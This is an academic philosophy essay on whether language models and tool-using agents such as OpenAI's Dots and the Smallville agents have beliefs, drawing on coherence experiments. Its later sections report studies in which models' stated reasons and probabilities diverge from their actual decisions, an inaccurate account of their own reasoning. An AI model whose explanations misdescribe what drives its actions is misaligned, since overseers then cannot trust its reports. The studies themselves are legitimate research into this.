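James could say that a model's words lead to things outside the text through the people who read them. In 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two awkward dates. Stone and Stojnić quote his report that it offered almost a dozen, "all of them real", and that his children were soon enrolled in one. GPT-5 can search the web, but the same could happen with a model that had only learned camp names from its training text. The chain runs from the name on the screen, through Klein's telephone call, to the camp. On Jackman's reading, James allows for this kind of help from other people.

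On Whyte's principle, though, the success is Klein's. He wanted a place at a camp, came to believe from the words on the screen that this one had places, and got what he wanted because his belief was true. Similarly, when a driver fills the tank in time because of the fuel gauge, nobody counts the success as the gauge's.

Perhaps readers are to a language model what follower bees are to a dancing honeybee, whose signal, unlike the gauge's, needs no interpreter. For the comparison to hold, readers' successes would have to help explain why the model produces the answers it does, as the success of past bees helps explain the dance. But Klein's enrolment changes nothing in the model unless his conversation later becomes training material. The raters do change the model, but most of them judge answers on a screen without acting on them. So success in the world is linked to the model's later behaviour,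 but much more weakly and less directly than in bees.

The answer's words get their meaning from the community of English speakers, not from Klein. If he misread the name of the camp, he would be wrong about what the answer said. The meaning doesn't come from the designers either. When a bank's computer prints a form letter, somebody decided what the letter should say, but as Stone and Stojnić point out, nobody at OpenAI decided what any particular answer would say.

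The contents of the model's internal states, if they have any, are a separate matter. They may have come from people without being derived in the way the gauge's content is. A child who learns geography from teachers still has beliefs of her own. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state acquires its content from whether it has that content independently of an interpreter. If a model exploits a match between its internal activity and the map of Europe, it does so whether or not anyone reads its answer. Needing other people's help to get anything done wouldn't count against it either. The man with the electrodes in his brain made his own request for soup, even though he could only choose letters and needed carers to bring it.

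He would also have noticed if they had brought him tea instead of the soup he wanted, and he could have asked again because of what was in the cup. If Klein arrives at the camp and finds it closed, the model cannot register this unless he types it. It may then produce an apology and the name of another camp, but it would have produced the same reply to the same message if the camp had been open.

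## Language models that act through tools

By late 2026, many language models no longer depend on a user to tell them facts such as whether a camp is closed. They run code, browse websites, send emails and make purchases. In September OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, each with its own computer in the cloud. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes one that detected that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared an invoice, and sent it once the user approved. By December, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, Dots could book restaurant tables and order groceries, and American subscribers could let them pay.

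### From a request to an effect

A Dot is a language agent, a system that is built around a language model and also acts. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains how such a system acts. Along with the user's message, a developer gives the model a list of tools, describing each tool and the format of its inputs. When the conversation requires a tool, the model writes a request in that format. An ordinary program reads the request, carries it out, and adds the result to the conversation as more text. The model then runs again on the longer text and may make another request or give its final answer.

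In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather where they are. The model first requests the user's location, and the program returns "San Francisco, CA". The model puts this into a second request, for the weather there, and the program returns 59°F and mostly cloudy. The model then suggests a light jacket. Sending an email works the same way, except that the program also changes something in the world.

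Tools may make a difference to what a language model's states are about, because the model's outputs regularly have effects and the model receives information about those effects. For example, if an email address doesn't exist, the program can return an error and the model can look for another address. Anthropic stresses that the model "never runs anything on its own", and the network still produces only text. That seems less important, since a brain also only sends signals to muscles, and the man with electrodes in his brain could only raise or lower a tone.

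### Beliefs in a text file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories of these states. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each has a file of English sentences describing its background, its goals and what it has observed. A language model picks out the relevant sentences, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers to plan it.

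Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start with dispositional theories. Robert Stalnaker defined belief much as Engel does, as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. He defined desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring about what one desires if one's beliefs were true. The party planner seems to qualify, because it goes round the town issuing invitations and would presumably have acted differently if its file had listed everyone as away.

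Interpretive theories give the same result. According to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour. If we didn't attribute to the agent the goal of holding a party, its day would look like a long series of unconnected conversations.

Finally, representational theories say that a belief is an inner representation with the right causal powers. Jerry Fodor required states that can be true or false, cause things, and largely behave as common sense expects beliefs and desires to. The sentences in the agent's file can be true or false, and they affect what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent thinks in English.

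This last argument is the weakest of the three as an answer to the status question. The sentences in the file can be true or false because English speakers gave the words their meaning. The words on the back of the woman's train ticket also mean that her bicycle is unlocked. If she always consulted the ticket before acting, they would affect what she did, but their content would still be derived. Fodor himself thought a further theory had to explain how inner representations get their content. The other two arguments don't depend on the sentences being in English, since the agent would behave the same way if its file were in a code that nobody else could read.

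Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss several objections. If language agents have no conscious experiences, they lack one of Schwitzgebel's three kinds of disposition and are at best borderline believers. They would also have no desires at all if desiring something is being disposed to take pleasure in it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories don't require consciousness. They argue that if aliens arrived, we could know the aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. That may be so, but we might find it easy to credit the aliens with beliefs partly because we assumed they were conscious.

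Psychofunctionalists define belief by its role in the scientific account of the human mind. They may deny that language agents have beliefs, because the agents' internal workings are so different from ours. The usual objection is that this definition would also deny beliefs to any alien whose mind worked differently from ours.

Another objection is that the argument would also seem to apply to fictional characters. If a novelist gives her characters beliefs and desires and works out, scene by scene, what each of them would do, the characters would seem to meet the same conditions as the agents in Smallville. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer by comparing the characters to a marionette. However complicated its movements, a marionette has no mind, because the explanation of each movement involves the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that a system has its own beliefs and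 desires only if its behaviour has an explanation that doesn't involve somebody else's thoughts about that very behaviour.

This condition excludes the novelist's characters, but it is hard to apply to agents that work with people. The Dot sent its invoice because the user had thought about sending it and agreed. An employee who needs a manager's signature is in the same position, and we don't consider the employee a puppet. The condition also gives an odd result in Smallville, where the same language model worked out what every resident would do. If the model had thoughts about the residents' behaviour, they would be like the novelist's characters, so they could have minds only if the model had no such thoughts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to an agent's cerebral cortex, which would make it part of the agent rather than a separate puppeteer, but the residents all share one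 model, while people each have their own cortex.

They are more doubtful about language models without this extra machinery, because it isn't clear that such models have desires stable enough to make them agents.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

A single answer from a language model may not reflect a settled belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could explain many different answers. They used three kinds of case: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might secretly be werewolves, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each of 500 cases of each kind, they collected 16 answers, of which three were judgements of probability and 13 were yes-or-no decisions.

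Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. For example, Smolin and Wilder told a model to recommend screening a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 10%. Separately, they told it that missing a case would cost nine times as much as screening a healthy patient. They also offered it a bet that would win nine points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when

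9*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.1

so all three questions should get the same answer.

They then supposed that behind the 16 answers there was one number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each decision they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

where *b* is positive and the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A stronger belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely, and *a* and *b* can differ from one decision to another. Having estimated *a* and *b* from some cases, they worked out *z* for a new case from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

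Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. One measure was how often the predictions correctly ranked two cases that got different answers, where guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. For the best models, the predictions were still accurate for a way of asking the question, or a kind of case, that they had left out when estimating *a* and *b*. Allowing a second hidden number made no noticeable difference.

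The weaker models also gave different answers to equivalent questions. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was described in other terms, an effect largely absent from the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder aren't quite consistent about what this means. At one point they suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, though perhaps not as probabilities, but in their conclusion they write that early models are "not necessarily productively viewed as having beliefs".

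The experiment comes close to testing Whyte's idea that a belief must guide action in combination with any desire, since the stated costs and payoffs serve as desires. Like Joe's belief about beer, the best models' estimate that a patient is ill has no standard effect of its own. This is good evidence that these models have a state with several uses, unlike the solubility of salt.

Coherence shows that the answers have a common source, but it is much weaker evidence about what that source is about. Suppose a hospital has a simple calculator that turns a patient's age and weight into a risk score, and somebody programs it to answer all 16 questions from that score. The calculator would pass the test almost perfectly, although few people would say that it believed anything about kidneys. The test also relies on the assumption that the answers are about kidney disease because the questions are.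 As with Rex and Tibbles, the answers would fit together just as well if the words stood for other things.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Freire and colleagues add that consistent answers might only strengthen the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding, though its simple rules gave them no reason to. The models in this experiment also had no tools, so choosing to screen a patient did not lead to any actual screening.

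### Gaps between saying and doing

Other researchers have looked for differences between a model's reports and its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. Suppose a model gives two patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only the one who has it. If this happens regularly, the decisions contain information that the stated probabilities leave out. Yamin's team found such information, usually a small amount, in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset they tested. Using the decision along with the probability improved predictions of the true condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 or 6% for the others.

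A model's stated reasons can also be wrong. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated differently on efficacy, safety and other features. A simple formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80.4% of its new ones. But the feature the model named as most important matched the formula's only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula, which got about one choice in five wrong, but the models' explanations still often differed from the pattern in their choices.

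These decisions were also only answers to questions. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had to move through a small maze, fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained separate programs to read the model's position and progress from its internal activity, and used its choices to estimate how much it valued each situation. They then compared each move with the best one according to the model's own apparent beliefs and values. Its moves fell short of the best by an average of 0.467 when it had to move at once, and 0.268 when it could write out its reasoning first.

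The improvement after reasoning didn't come from more accurate beliefs, since the programs could read the model's position less precisely after reasoning than before. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimated values correctly predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing among four directions would give 25%.

The intervention experiments by Okcu's team are more informative. When the team gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning. When they edited the model's internal activity during reasoning, the move changed much less. So an observer may be able to read a fact from a network that makes little use of it. This matters for Williams, who requires the system to exploit the match between its states and the world.

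In three cases the model moved towards a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Tom, walking to his office without his keys, would also have answered correctly if asked. A theorist who counts only action would say the model took the way to be clear, while Schwitzgebel could treat it as an in-between case, like Geraldine's belief about her son.

Such gaps don't show that models lack beliefs, since people have them too, but they do mean that one has to specify which model one means. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that the most advanced models it covers rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. Models that researchers had further trained on a narrow task, often to produce a fault for study, typically contradicted themselves a great deal.

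### The same weights with and without tools

A developer can use the same weights, the connection strengths set during training, first as a chatbot and then as an agent. Suppose a father wants a place for his daughter at Hillside Camp.

| Set-up | What the model produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no tools | Advice to ring Hillside Camp | Nothing, unless the father rings |
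| A list of tools, but no program to run them | A request to book a place at Hillside Camp | Nothing |
| A list of tools and a program to run them | The same request | The program books a place, or returns a message that the camp is closed |

One could say that the model's states gain content in the third set-up. Its request now succeeds only if the camp has a place, so the system itself can succeed or fail, and not just the father. A theory that requires a state to take part in real action implies this conclusion.

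But the second and third set-ups are exactly alike inside the model until the program replies. If the program crashed for a minute, the model's states would stop being about the camp and then start again. Jackman also lets surroundings help fix what a thought is about, but in his example they determine which copy of a book he has in mind, while here they would determine whether there is any content at all. The theory would also have to say that a man's thoughts lose their content when a surgeon paralyses him with curare.

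The other answer is that the model was already disposed to act but had no opportunity to as a chatbot. The second set-up is good evidence for this, because a list of tools only adds text, the model's usual input, and the model produces the right request whether or not a program is there to run it. On this answer, the missing program masks the disposition.

Strawson's defenders would ask whether adding tools turns the model into an agent. If it does, the model without tools was only disposed to acquire a disposition to act. The example of the Weather Watcher's awning suggests how to decide, since the answer there depended on whether the engineers had wired in the tendency or the creature had found its own use for the motor. A developer who adds a booking tool describes what it does but needn't specify every situation that calls for it. If the developer swapped the names of the booking and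 cancelling tools and updated their descriptions to match, a capable model would still choose the right one.

But the model may have this ability only because its makers trained it to use tools. Anthropic says it has trained Claude on thousands of successful sequences of actions with certain standard tools, such as those for editing files. An older model that had only learned to predict text might respond to a list of tools by adding more items to the list. Its makers would have to change its weights to give it the disposition to use tools, because it would have no such disposition for a connected program to unmask.

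Theories based on function also tie content to training rather than to the moment a model is connected to tools. On Shea's account, a state can get its content from successes that helped shape the system. If training rewards a model when its code runs, success no longer depends on a rater's opinion. This would solve part of Williams's problem with human feedback. States that got their content this way would keep it when someone used the same weights to run a chatbot.

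If the second answer is right, a lack of tools is no reason to deny content to a chatbot with such training, on theories that require only a disposition to act. But these theories still need a desire for the chatbot's beliefs to combine with. A model with the same weights would book a place for one user and cancel it for another, and in Smallville the desire for a party came from a file. So the weights may supply something like beliefs and the text something like desires, in which case the disposition to act belongs to the weights and text together.

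Even the beliefs may depend partly on the text. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked them for probabilities. The line of reasoning a model was continuing accounted for about half of the variation in its answers to a given case. The father's chatbot may conclude after a long discussion that Hillside Camp is probably full, while a chatbot running on the same weights in another conversation concludes the opposite. Adding the booking tool to both conversations could then produce different actions.
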